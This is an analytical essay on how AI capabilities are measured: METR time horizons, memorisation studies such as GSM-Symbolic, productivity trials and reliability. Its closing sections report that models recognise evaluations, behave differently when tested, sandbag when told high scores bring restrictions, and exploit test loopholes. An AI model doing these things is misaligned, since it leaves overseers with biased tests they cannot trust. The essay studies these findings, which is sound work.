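METR replaced the exhausted set of tasks in November 2026 with one that includes tasks that would take people far longer. In their update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the model abilities that matter for AI research as growing fast and becoming harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports, citing The Information, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

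The 2026 Report's table of abilities lists "independently executing multi-day projects" among the things that most experts agree AI cannot do. AI can now do this for software projects that have a clear goal and an automatic check.

It may still be true where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how METR also gave models more open-ended work. One task was to design new tests of AI systems for METR's own researchers, who found none of the results useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning may account for much of the difference, because it works best when a computer can check the answer. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who was in the writing group for both full editions of the report, told reporters that he welcomed the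 more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

OpenAI's internal figures seem at first to contradict the working-week horizon. "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is a 50% horizon of roughly two to three hours, on work that includes a lot of coding. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

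The two results may be compatible, because OpenAI's researchers know their own systems and METR's testers start without that knowledge. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the same ratio applied here, work that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours would take a newcomer 15 to 54 hours, a range that includes a working week. This is only a rough check, because the ratio comes from a small set of METR's own code.

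## Memorisation or reasoning: experiments with altered and unseen questions

An AI agent that fixes a bug may have worked out the repair or may have seen the same repair in its training data. Its benchmark score is the same in both cases, but an agent that relied on its training data may fail on a bug that nobody has fixed before. Every full edition of the International AI Safety Report raises this doubt about high scores. Researchers have tested it mainly by altering old questions or writing new ones, then checking whether scores drop.

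### Two kinds of memorisation

"Memorisation" covers two things in this debate. One is contamination, where a test's questions or answers are in the training data and a model can reproduce them. The other is reliance on familiar patterns, where the model has never seen the question but has seen thousands that look like it, and applies the procedure that usually goes with that kind of wording.

If contamination produced a high score, the score should fall when someone changes the names and numbers in each question, because the memorised answers no longer fit. If familiar patterns produced it, new names should matter little, but the score should fall when a question looks familiar and needs an unusual procedure.

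Reasoning is harder to define. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) defines logical reasoning as a process in which a person or machine uses logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. This suggests testing how far a model's accuracy on a type of problem depends on the problem's logic rather than its wording or popularity. By this test, reasoning is a matter of degree, and people would not score perfectly either.

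Some sceptics mean more than this by "genuine" reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues compare their definition to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding a word. If genuine reasoning requires understanding in Searle's sense, no test score could show whether a system has it. The experiments below test only for reasoning in the practical sense, which is the sense that matters for predicting what a system will do next.

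### School problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a widely used set of school-level word problems, which makes it a natural place to look for contamination. Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 of its questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new tests of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them. They also made harder versions by adding clauses, and a set named GSM-NoOp in which each question contains a sentence irrelevant to the answer.

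| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions made little difference to the strongest models. GPT-4o's score fell by a tenth of a point and o1-mini's rose slightly. Still, 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on the average new version, which is what contamination would produce.

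Statisticians have disputed whether these gaps mean anything. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treats the score on the original questions as exact. Desi Ivanova and two co-authors objected that 100 questions are a small sample, so the original score has its own margin of error, about seven points either way for a model scoring 85%. On their preferred test, the drops are not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from Ivanova's assumptions but don't share them. Scores fell for many models, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, every model would show a drop.

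This part of the study provides weak evidence of contamination in smaller models and almost no evidence that contamination inflated the best models' scores.

### The irrelevant sentence

GSM-NoOp produced much larger drops in accuracy. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Another question gives today's prices for some school supplies and mentions that they were 10% cheaper last year. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off today's prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

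The 2025 Report cites this experiment for a "17.5% reduction in accuracy" in a preview version of o1. The reduction is in percentage points, from 94.9% on the full GSM8K test to 77.4% on GSM-NoOp. A fairer comparison would use the same templates without the extra sentence. The model scored 92.7% on those, so the drop is 15.3 points. In both comparisons, the share of wrong answers at least tripled.

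Bengio also describes the inserted sentences as "obviously irrelevant". Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote them to seem relevant, which makes the mistake easier to understand. People who write word problems rarely include irrelevant details, so a child in an exam might also wonder what to do with the small kiwis. Mirzadeh and colleagues give no scores for pupils, so their study cannot show how often people make the same mistake.

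The researchers checked whether the models merely needed a hint. Before each question, they showed the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the distracting sentence, so the models could copy the right procedure. Most of the models they highlighted did no better, although a few weaker ones improved a lot. This is good evidence that the models relied on familiar patterns. Every number matters in ordinary school problems, and the models of 2024 treated that as a rule even when it produced wrong answers.

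The First Key Update misreports a result from GSM-Symbolic, making reasoning models look far more fragile than the study found. Bengio writes that their performance can drop "by as much as 65%" when someone rephrases the benchmark questions. The 65% drop was for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model that is not a reasoning model, and it came from adding an irrelevant sentence. The two reasoning models in the study lost 17.5 and 29.1 points on that test. When the researchers changed only the names and numbers, which is the closest thing in the study to rephrasing, the same two models lost 2.2 and 0.6 points against their full GSM8K scores. The paper's abstract probably caused the confusion, because it mentions drops of "up to 65%" across all state-of-the-art models.

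### Problems with more steps

In the 2025 Report, Bengio cites two studies, including GSM-Symbolic, in which errors rose faster than the number of steps would explain. If a model has the same chance of an error at every step, each additional step should multiply its accuracy by the same factor. Accuracy that falls by a larger factor with each added step suggests that something besides accumulated errors makes long problems harder.

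Mirzadeh and colleagues lengthened their questions one clause at a time. In the basic version of one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. The next version adds a second price cut after 25 minutes, which lowers the total to $24. The longest version also adds a 25% discount on any bill over $10, which makes the answer $18.

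Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 85.9% on shortened questions to 80.7%, 63.4% and 37.5% as clauses were added. It kept 94%, then 79%, then 59% of its previous accuracy with each addition, so the decline sped up. But o1-preview showed no overall decline, scoring 93.6%, 92.7%, 95.4% and 94.0% on the same four levels.

Bengio concludes from the two studies that people cannot rely on general-purpose AI for complex problems. That is fair for the smaller models in GSM-Symbolic, but not for the strongest model in the same results table, which was the best guide to where the technology was going. The measurement is also less precise than it looks, because an added clause does not always add exactly one step, as Mirzadeh and colleagues point out. A conditional discount is probably harder to handle than another price band, so some of the acceleration may come from harder steps.

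### Rare numbers and reversed facts

Counting 30 objects should be about as easy as counting 29, so the logic doesn't explain any difference in accuracy. Bengio cites two studies in which language models failed more often at counting and arithmetic when the numbers were rare in their training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues mention a similar 2022 finding by Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues that models did better on terms that appeared more often in training.

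These results show that familiarity helps, but not that it is the only thing models rely on. People also find 12 × 12 easier than 13 × 17 and can still do both. The size of the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar problems is the useful measure, but neither edition of the report gives it. Rare numbers also cannot explain the GSM-Symbolic drops, because Mirzadeh and colleagues kept their numbers in the usual range and found that the two models they checked added numbers of up to four digits nearly perfectly.

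Another failure is that models can learn a fact in one direction only. The Interim Report and the 2025 Report both give the example "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany". A model trained on this sentence may still be unable to say who the ninth Chancellor was. Language models learn by predicting the next word from the words before it, so the sentence trains a model to continue from the name to the office, but not from the office to the name.

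This gap is striking because going from "A is B" to "B is A" is about the simplest possible inference, but it mostly reflects how training stores information. A chatbot can easily name the ninth Chancellor when the sentence is in the prompt. Famous facts also appear on the internet in both orders, so the problem should show up mainly with obscure ones. Bengio softened the claim slightly between editions, from a model that "will not automatically" answer to one that "will not always" do so. The 2026 Report's account of current abilities no longer mentions the problem.

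### Looking for contamination directly

Researchers can also look for test questions in a model's output. The study that found models reproducing SWE-bench Verified problems word for word used this method. Such overlap shows that a model has seen the questions, but not how many of its correct answers depended on having seen them, because it might have solved some of the problems anyway.

Comparing models' results on old and new editions of a recurring exam can help distinguish memorisation from reasoning. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American school competition AIME. Human contestants did better in 2025, which suggests that the 2025 exam was easier, but the models did worse on it. The most natural explanation is that the models' training data included the 2024 problems and their solutions. Shojaee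 and colleagues rightly offer this only as a possibility, since a model can do well or badly on a 15-problem exam by luck.

Contamination is the easier kind of memorisation to deal with, because testers can remove most of it by keeping the questions secret or generating new ones for each test. Secrecy doesn't stop a model from benefiting from familiar patterns, since practice with a well-known format still helps it answer secret questions in that format.

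### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

In June 2025 Shojaee and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by replacing school mathematics with four puzzles whose size they could adjust. Their paper, which shares four authors with GSM-Symbolic, became the most disputed evidence in the debate. The best known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

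Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below the token limit. Putting the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt did not help.

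A reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Lawsen credits most of it to the AI model Claude Opus. Its strongest point is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had marked the models wrong for failing to solve these cases, which they have since dropped.

Lawsen's objection about the Tower of Hanoi is weaker. He argues that the models reached the limit on answer length or cut their answers short to save space, and quotes one model's output about stopping "to avoid making this too long". By his own estimate of ten tokens a move, the solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, a small fraction of the limit, and he accepts that the models failed well before reaching it. Shojaee and colleagues reply that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move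 40 of 255, long before length could matter.

He also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and they nearly always got it right, though he ran few trials. The result is weak evidence of reasoning, because many textbooks contain such programs and a model that had only memorised one would pass too.

Another explanation is that the models knew the procedure and made occasional slips. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. If every move had the same chance of being right, that chance would be about 99.3%, because 0.993 multiplied by itself 255 times is roughly 0.18. The same rate predicts the following:

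| Disks | Moves needed | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

A model with a steady error rate of less than one move in a hundred would therefore appear to "collapse" between seven and nine disks, about where DeepSeek-R1 did, without any sudden breakdown in reasoning. However, a constant error rate does not explain all the results. It would put the first error in a failed eight-disk attempt at around move 90 on average, not the observed move 40. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed earlier with 12 disks than with 10, which a constant rate would not produce.

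In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few moves at a time and restarted from the resulting position. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without breaking a rule or making progress. Length limits therefore do not fully explain the failures, and Shojaee and colleagues were largely right on this point.

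The result for River Crossing was the opposite. Once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled up to 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. This is less impressive than it sounds, because any number of pairs can cross by repeating a short routine in which two pairs cross and one pair rows back. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result with three pairs is more telling. It had little trouble with this puzzle, which has an 11-move solution, whereas Shojaee and colleagues had stressed that their models failed on it and suggested that examples were scarce on the web. Four and five pairs with a boat for three remained hard because few sequences of moves work.

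The Tower of Hanoi results are weak evidence of memorisation, because the procedure is one of the most familiar in computer science and a model that relied on memory should have done well. The models were unable to carry out a long procedure without a mistake. *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of tests built to resist contamination, gives an example from a small model. Qwen3-4B, answering without a long chain of thought, played a seven-disk puzzle correctly for 22 moves and made an illegal move on the 23rd. It continued to move 63 and then declared the puzzle finished, although 63 is the correct number of moves for six disks.

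Shojaee and colleagues deliberately gave the models no tools, comparing this to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. That is reasonable for studying the model, but the result matters less to a policymaker, because an agent that has to carry out a thousand exact steps can write a program to do it.

In the First Key Update of October 2025, Bengio describes the paper as "one study" in which reasoning models could not solve problems above a certain complexity, and infers that their success may rest on "sophisticated pattern-matching". He frames the question as a debate but cites none of the replies in this passage, although Lawsen's had been public since June. He also does not mention there that some of the puzzles were impossible to solve.

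### Problems that nobody had published

The 2025 Report also gives the case for reasoning. Bengio writes that AI systems sometimes do well on hard problems whose solutions they had no chance to memorise, citing olympiad medals and the ARC puzzles. He also cites two studies in which models generalised to situations outside their training, but does not describe what either study involved.

The examples were weaker evidence at the time than they look. The 2024 mathematics medal went to systems that depended on proof-checking software, and the high ARC scores before o3 came from programs built around language models. These results showed that a system containing a model could solve new problems, but not that the model could do so alone. Later evidence is much better, since general-purpose models reached gold-medal standard in 2025 and have since done well on newer versions of ARC.

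A new problem also rules out only contamination. Olympiad questions are new each year, but they resemble thousands of published ones, which is why contestants train on those. Someone who thinks that models match patterns can therefore accept every medal and say that the published questions contained the patterns. Testing that view requires problems that resist the known methods. The best evidence of that sort is GPT-6 Astra's two solutions on the Erdős test, since nobody had written them down for it to copy and the usual methods had presumably not been enough.

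### Does the report's resolution follow?

In the 2025 Report, Bengio resolves the dispute by arguing that memorisation in some studies "does not imply the absence of more advanced processes like reasoning". Some models may memorise while others reason, and a single model may do both.

Evidence that a model memorises does not logically rule out reasoning, since a student who has memorised the times tables can still solve an equation. GSM-Symbolic contains an example of both in o1-preview, which handled longer questions without losing accuracy but was misled by an irrelevant remark about last year's prices.

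The statement rules out very little. It would be true of a model that reasoned its way to 95% of its answers and of one that did so for 5%, and a policymaker would want to know which. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to half of a test and can work out 60% of any questions of that type. It will score 80% on that test, with 50 points from memory and 30 from working out answers, but 60% on a new test. The 60% score predicts how it will do on new work. The practical question is therefore how well a model performs when memory can't help, and researchers can answer it without deciding whether the model "really" reasons.

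The resolution also mostly addresses the easier objection, that models store the solutions. Good results on unseen problems are a weaker answer to Mirzadeh and colleagues, who already grant that models can match fairly abstract reasoning steps but think this falls short of formal reasoning. That disagreement is partly about words. If a model has learned patterns general enough to solve most new problems, much of what people call reasoning may consist of the same thing. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reject both labels and describe reasoning models as "searchers in a discrete state space we barely understand", meaning that the models try out possible steps, partly by chance, in a way that nobody can yet map.

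### How the wording changed

The Interim Report is the most sceptical edition. It says that unexpected weaknesses on some benchmarks indicate that models "partly or fully rely on memorising patterns" instead of using robust reasoning. It also reports a general consensus that AI falls short of human-level reasoning.

The 2025 Report keeps the phrase about memorising patterns but now attributes it, writing that "some researchers hypothesise" that this is the cause. The passage on unseen problems follows directly. The change was an improvement because a weakness on a benchmark can have several causes. GSM-Symbolic, which Bengio cites for the strongest sceptical claim, also offers its explanation as a hypothesis. Bengio quotes the view that AI "cannot perform genuine logical reasoning" but adds that expert opinions are mixed.

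By October 2025, "reasoning models" had become the ordinary name for a type of product, which made it awkward to argue about whether models reason. In a footnote to the First Key Update, Bengio explains that "reasoning" and "think" refer to observable changes in how models process information. He writes that it is still a matter of scientific and philosophical debate whether this is reasoning in a deeper sense.

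The 2026 Report's section on current capabilities hardly touches that debate. Bengio and colleagues define reasoning systems by their behaviour, as systems that break problems into smaller steps and compare possible answers. They mention memorisation only when discussing contaminated benchmarks, where a score may reflect stored answers. Their table of things AI cannot do is also relevant to the debate, since it includes problems that need "heavy compositional reasoning".

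Policymakers lost nothing when the philosophical question was dropped, because they can't act on it. But the 2026 section also dropped most of the discussion of models' reliance on familiar patterns, which was useful. A government that reads the section would learn to ask developers whether the test questions were in the training data, but not whether the test resembles what the model has practised, which is a better guide to how the model will do on an unfamiliar task.

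### What has lapsed and what has lasted

Several of the sceptical findings no longer describe the best models, and some were out of date when the report cited them. In 2024, GPT-4o could handle new names and numbers, and o1-preview could handle longer questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the three-pair River Crossing puzzle, which the reasoning models tested by Shojaee and colleagues could not. Models have also solved open mathematical problems, which contradicts the strongest claim, that they can only repeat solutions from their training data.

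Contamination remains a measurement problem because most developers still do not disclose their training data. Models also still made slips in long procedures when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested them in 2025, although several generations of models have come out since. If the error rate fell from one move in 150 to one in 10,000, a model would solve the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi about 90% of the time, but it would almost always fail the 15-disk version unless it used a program.

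Unfamiliar formats still cause models trouble, at least for a while. Leading models failed almost completely at ARC-AGI-3's interactive format when it appeared, but made up most of the gap to people within eight months. Someone who uses a model on a task that no benchmark covers may likewise find that it does badly at first. The developer may fix this quickly, but only if the developer knows about the task.

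The 2026 Report still states that adding irrelevant information to mathematics problems can significantly reduce accuracy, but it names no model and gives no figure. Its single citation for the claim is to company research, probably GSM-Symbolic. The effect was already shrinking within that study. Compared with the same questions without the extra sentence, Phi-3-mini lost 63 points, GPT-4o lost 32 and o1-preview lost 15. On that trend the best models of late 2026 should lose very little, but a trend across five models from 2024 is a poor substitute for a measurement. Mirzadeh and colleagues have published their templates, so testing a current model on them would take little effort.

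## Evidence from real use: productivity studies and reliability

The later editions of the report compare AI's performance in tests with its performance in practice, because even small changes to a test can affect the results. In 2024, one irrelevant sentence was enough to lower a model's score on school mathematics, and workplaces differ from benchmarks in many more ways. The evidence on practice comes mostly from experiments with and without AI, tests that imitate office work, and accounts of AI failing after release. This evidence often conflicts with benchmark results, and the different sources sometimes conflict with each other.

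### From a test score to a result at work

Most benchmarks consist of well-defined tasks that a computer can mark. Bengio and colleagues point out that models can pass some benchmarks, especially multiple-choice tests, by using shortcuts. They also point out that nobody can write a test for every use people will find after release.

Adapting a model can also change its behaviour without changing its benchmark scores. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored similarly to more reliable models on benchmarks.

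Results also vary between users. The technology publisher O'Reilly describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 workers who used AI for tasks outside their expertise. AI helped all of them equally with brainstorming, but when they carried out the work, those whose skills were far from the subject did 13% worse than specialists.

On long tasks, one mistake can spoil everything that follows. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot repair its mistakes will finish a 10-step task 60% of the time and a 30-step task only 21% of the time. If it repairs half of its mistakes, its success rate on the 30-step task rises to 47%. A benchmark of short questions measures accuracy on single steps but not the ability to repair mistakes.

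How much a score matters also depends on the consequences of failure. Useful work usually needs a high success rate, so no company would give its accounts to an agent that succeeds 5% of the time. But some kinds of harm need only one success, and an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts with the same agent has a 92% chance of at least one. This is why the 2026 Report can claim both that tests often overstate how useful AI is and that they may miss dangerous abilities.

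### Why the Copilot results differ

GitHub Copilot is a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. The 2025 Report's range of productivity gains, from 8–22% to 56%, combines two very different experiments.

The 56% comes from a 2023 study by researchers mostly at Microsoft and GitHub, which sells Copilot. They recruited 95 freelance programmers and asked them to write the same small web server from scratch. Those with Copilot took 56% less time. The 8–22% comes from companies that gave Copilot to randomly chosen programmers and counted the code changes each submitted per week.

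The two figures are in different units. Someone who needs 56% less time can do about 2.3 times as much per hour, an increase of 127%. The range in the 2025 Report is therefore much wider than it looks, at 8% to 127% when measured by output.

Most of this gap probably comes from differences in the work. Writing a common type of program from scratch suits an AI trained on many similar programs. Employees also have to understand old code, review colleagues' changes and go to meetings. Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25–35% of software work. If AI halved the time programmers spend writing code, the whole job would take only 12.5–17.5% less time.

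The First Key Update reports a newer result from experiments at several large companies, in which developers with AI code completion finished 26% more tasks. Less experienced developers gained more, as the 2025 edition had also found.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting large jobs into pieces that would take an hour or two. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on it.

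The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so it only just excludes zero. The developers were also an unusual group. Bengio explains that they knew their large, complex codebases well, so writing the code themselves may have been faster than explaining the job to an AI. This fits METR's other finding that maintainers are much faster than outside contractors on the same changes. The same AI may therefore help newcomers a lot and maintainers very little.

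METR (2025) worried that people would overgeneralise the result and conclude that AI tools are not useful, even though it had recently found that AI could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. The two findings are compatible because an agent may finish a task on its own in a test and still slow down an expert who has to instruct it, wait for it and check its work.

The 2026 Report says the slowdown occurred on "complex coding tasks". This is slightly misleading, because the tasks were short. The developers' familiarity with the code explains the slowdown better than the difficulty of the tasks does.

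### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. The 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR (2026) reported that tasks now took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

The table puts these results and the Copilot results in the same unit. For the company experiments, the conversion assumes that people worked the same number of hours.

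| Experiment | Original result | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, one set task | 56% less time | −56% |
| Copilot, company experiments in the 2025 Report | 8–22% more output | −7% to −18% |
| Company experiments in the First Key Update | 26% more tasks | −21% |
| METR, early 2025 | 19% more time | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | 18% less time | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
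| METR, late 2025, new developers | 4% less time | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

METR considers its new data a poor guide to the true effect, mainly because developers had come to rely on AI. Some refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

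For example, suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on three of them but makes no difference to the other seven. AI would cut the total from 20 hours to 17, a saving of 15%. If the developer leaves those three tasks out of the experiment, it will show no saving.

METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis of the same data, explored these selection effects using values chosen to favour large speedups, and estimated a speedup of about 20%.

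Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long each task took. Some also produced work of a different quality with AI, or chose different kinds of tasks.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The survey asked how much more valuable AI had made their work, which can differ from how much faster they work. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would otherwise have taken a week. The speedup is large, but the gain in value could be small, because the researcher might never have built the dashboard without AI. According to O'Reilly, respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. The first trial is a good reason to distrust these estimates, since its participants were wrong about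 whether AI was helping them.

Data from whole teams also suggests that writing code faster can leave more work for the people who check it. O'Reilly cites an analysis of 28 million automated build-and-test runs by CircleCI, a company that sells this service. The number of runs had risen by 59%, but the median team merged 7% fewer changes into the main version of its software. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest share in five years. The 59% figure may be an average that a few heavy users of AI pulled up, so the contrast with merged changes could be smaller than it looks.

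### Simulated offices and paid work

Productivity studies measure people who use AI as a tool. To find out what AI can do alone, researchers give agents the kind of tasks that employees do. Bengio cites three such tests in the First Key Update:

- In customer service simulations, which experts judged realistic in 90% of cases, the best agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks.
- In a simulated software company, the best agents completed 30% of 175 tasks, such as finding information and writing emails.
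- On open-ended web tasks, such as planning trips and making purchases, the best model succeeded 12% of the time.

At about the same time, leading models were solving over 60% of SWE-bench Verified and winning gold medals in mathematics. These results support the claim that models do better on tests than in real use, but the office simulations are also tests, and a low score can mean that the agent struggled with the simulated software. The results are also more than a year old.

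Some newer tests use work that professionals have completed. The 2026 Report cites four of them in a single sentence but gives none of their results, two of which differ widely. In OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In the first results, from September 2025, the best model matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published a month later, uses 240 projects by freelancers. The best agent completed only 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard.

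The choice of tasks explains much of the difference. GDPval gives the model clear instructions and the files it needs, and mostly asks for something like a report or a spreadsheet. The freelance projects include animation, architecture and game design, which require specialised software and many kinds of files. Although both studies sample real paid work, a government would expect rapid automation of office work if it saw only the GDPval result, and almost none if it saw only the freelance result.

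Customers' decisions also provide indirect evidence of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of one online platform where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% in the four months after ChatGPT's release. This shows that some clients found AI good enough, or cheap enough, to replace a freelancer. The First Key Update also cites a finding that organisations brought only 5% of task-specific generative AI systems into regular use, compared with 40% of general-purpose language models. These figures are weak evidence of what AI can do, because adoption also depends on budgets, managers and existing software.

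### Jagged capabilities

A system has "jagged" capabilities if it does well at some hard tasks and fails at some that people find easy. The 2026 Report gives three examples of weaknesses: counting the objects in an image, reasoning about physical space, and recovering from basic errors in long workflows. The same systems could generate code and answer expert-level science questions.

The first two have a similar cause, in that models handle images less well than text. The First Key Update adds that leading models did much worse than people at recognising different views of the same object, a simple spatial task. Neither edition gives an error rate for counting or spatial reasoning, so readers can't tell how often models make these mistakes.

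For the third weakness, Bengio and colleagues write that agents often lose track of their progress and that even a simple pop-up advertisement can derail an entire task. For the claim about pop-ups, they cite *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-Ups*, which studies pop-ups that researchers designed to mislead agents. This is good evidence that agents are vulnerable to attack, but weaker evidence that they would fail because of an ordinary advertisement.

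Jaggedness matters because people infer one ability from another. An employer can safely assume that someone with a physics degree can count the chairs in a photograph, because those abilities go together in people, but they may not in an AI. A manager who sees an agent do excellent work on one task therefore learns less about how it will do on the next than they would from watching a new employee. Average scores don't show this unevenness, since a model that averages 80% might score 80% on every kind of task, or 100% on most kinds and close to zero on the rest.

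### Measured failures and incidents

The 2026 Report's section on reliability defines the term as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intended. It sorts failures into five types:

| Type of failure | Example in the 2026 Report |
|---|---|
| Hallucination (making things up) | Legal briefs that cite cases that do not exist |
| Basic reasoning failure | Wrong calculations |
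| Failure on unfamiliar input | Misclassifying an image because the lighting changed |
| Failure in using tools | Sending a user's private image to an outside service |
| Failure among several agents | Agents mismanaging a resource they share |

Agents make failures more dangerous because they act directly, which leaves people less time to step in. When several agents work together, one agent's error can spread to others, and agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake at the same time.

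The section has few measurements. The only failure rate in its text is from a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. It also charts scores on SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark of short factual questions. Newer models generally do better on it, but leading models still give confident wrong answers. Most of the other evidence is examples without rates. Two of the ten examples in the section's table of failures, the invented court cases and a nonexistent fare discount for bereaved passengers, clearly affected the public. Most of the others appear to come from research.

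An incident proves that a failure can happen, but nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how often the system worked. Counts of incidents can also mislead about trends. Bengio and colleagues write that AI has generally become more reliable and that businesses use it much more as a result. If the error rate halves while use grows tenfold, the number of failures rises fivefold, and news reports would make AI seem to be getting worse.

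There is hardly any evidence of either kind for agents. The International AI Safety Report describes systematic evaluations of agents' reliability as limited and lacking standards, and reports little evidence of failures involving several agents in real use. Its warnings about agents therefore rest mainly on reasoning about what could go wrong, which is sensible but does not show how often failures happen.

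High reliability also takes many trials to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, under conditions that resemble real use. The report states that no combination of methods ensures the reliability that critical fields need. This partly reflects the limits of AI systems and partly the difficulty of proving that a system is reliable.

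### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. The 2026 Report finds this assumption increasingly unsafe because models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. In October 2025, the First Key Update attributed the evidence to "a small number of studies". Four months later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that models "now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests".

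Testers use a sample of a model's behaviour to predict how it will behave in real use. If the model can recognise a test and acts differently when it does, the sample is biased, and adding more questions of the same kind will not help. Suppose a model recognises 60% of test questions as tests and always behaves well on those, but misbehaves on 5% of the rest. The test will show a failure rate of 2%, but the rate in real use, where nothing looks like a test, will be 5%.

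The problem is most serious for tests of how a model tends to behave, such as whether it follows safety rules. For tests of ability, the main worry is sandbagging, which some models did in experiments when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Models have no such reason to do badly on an ordinary mathematics benchmark. Loopholes cause the opposite error, since a model that finds one scores higher than it should.

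Researchers can sometimes spot this in a model's chain of thought. The 2026 Report prints extracts in which OpenAI's o3 writes about whether it is being tested. But the First Key Update notes that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, so the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that a model has not recognised the test. Both editions also stress that most of this evidence comes from laboratories. The evidence is a good reason to doubt reassuring test results, but it does not show how often released models behave worse than they did in tests.

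### Does the report weigh the evidence or list it?

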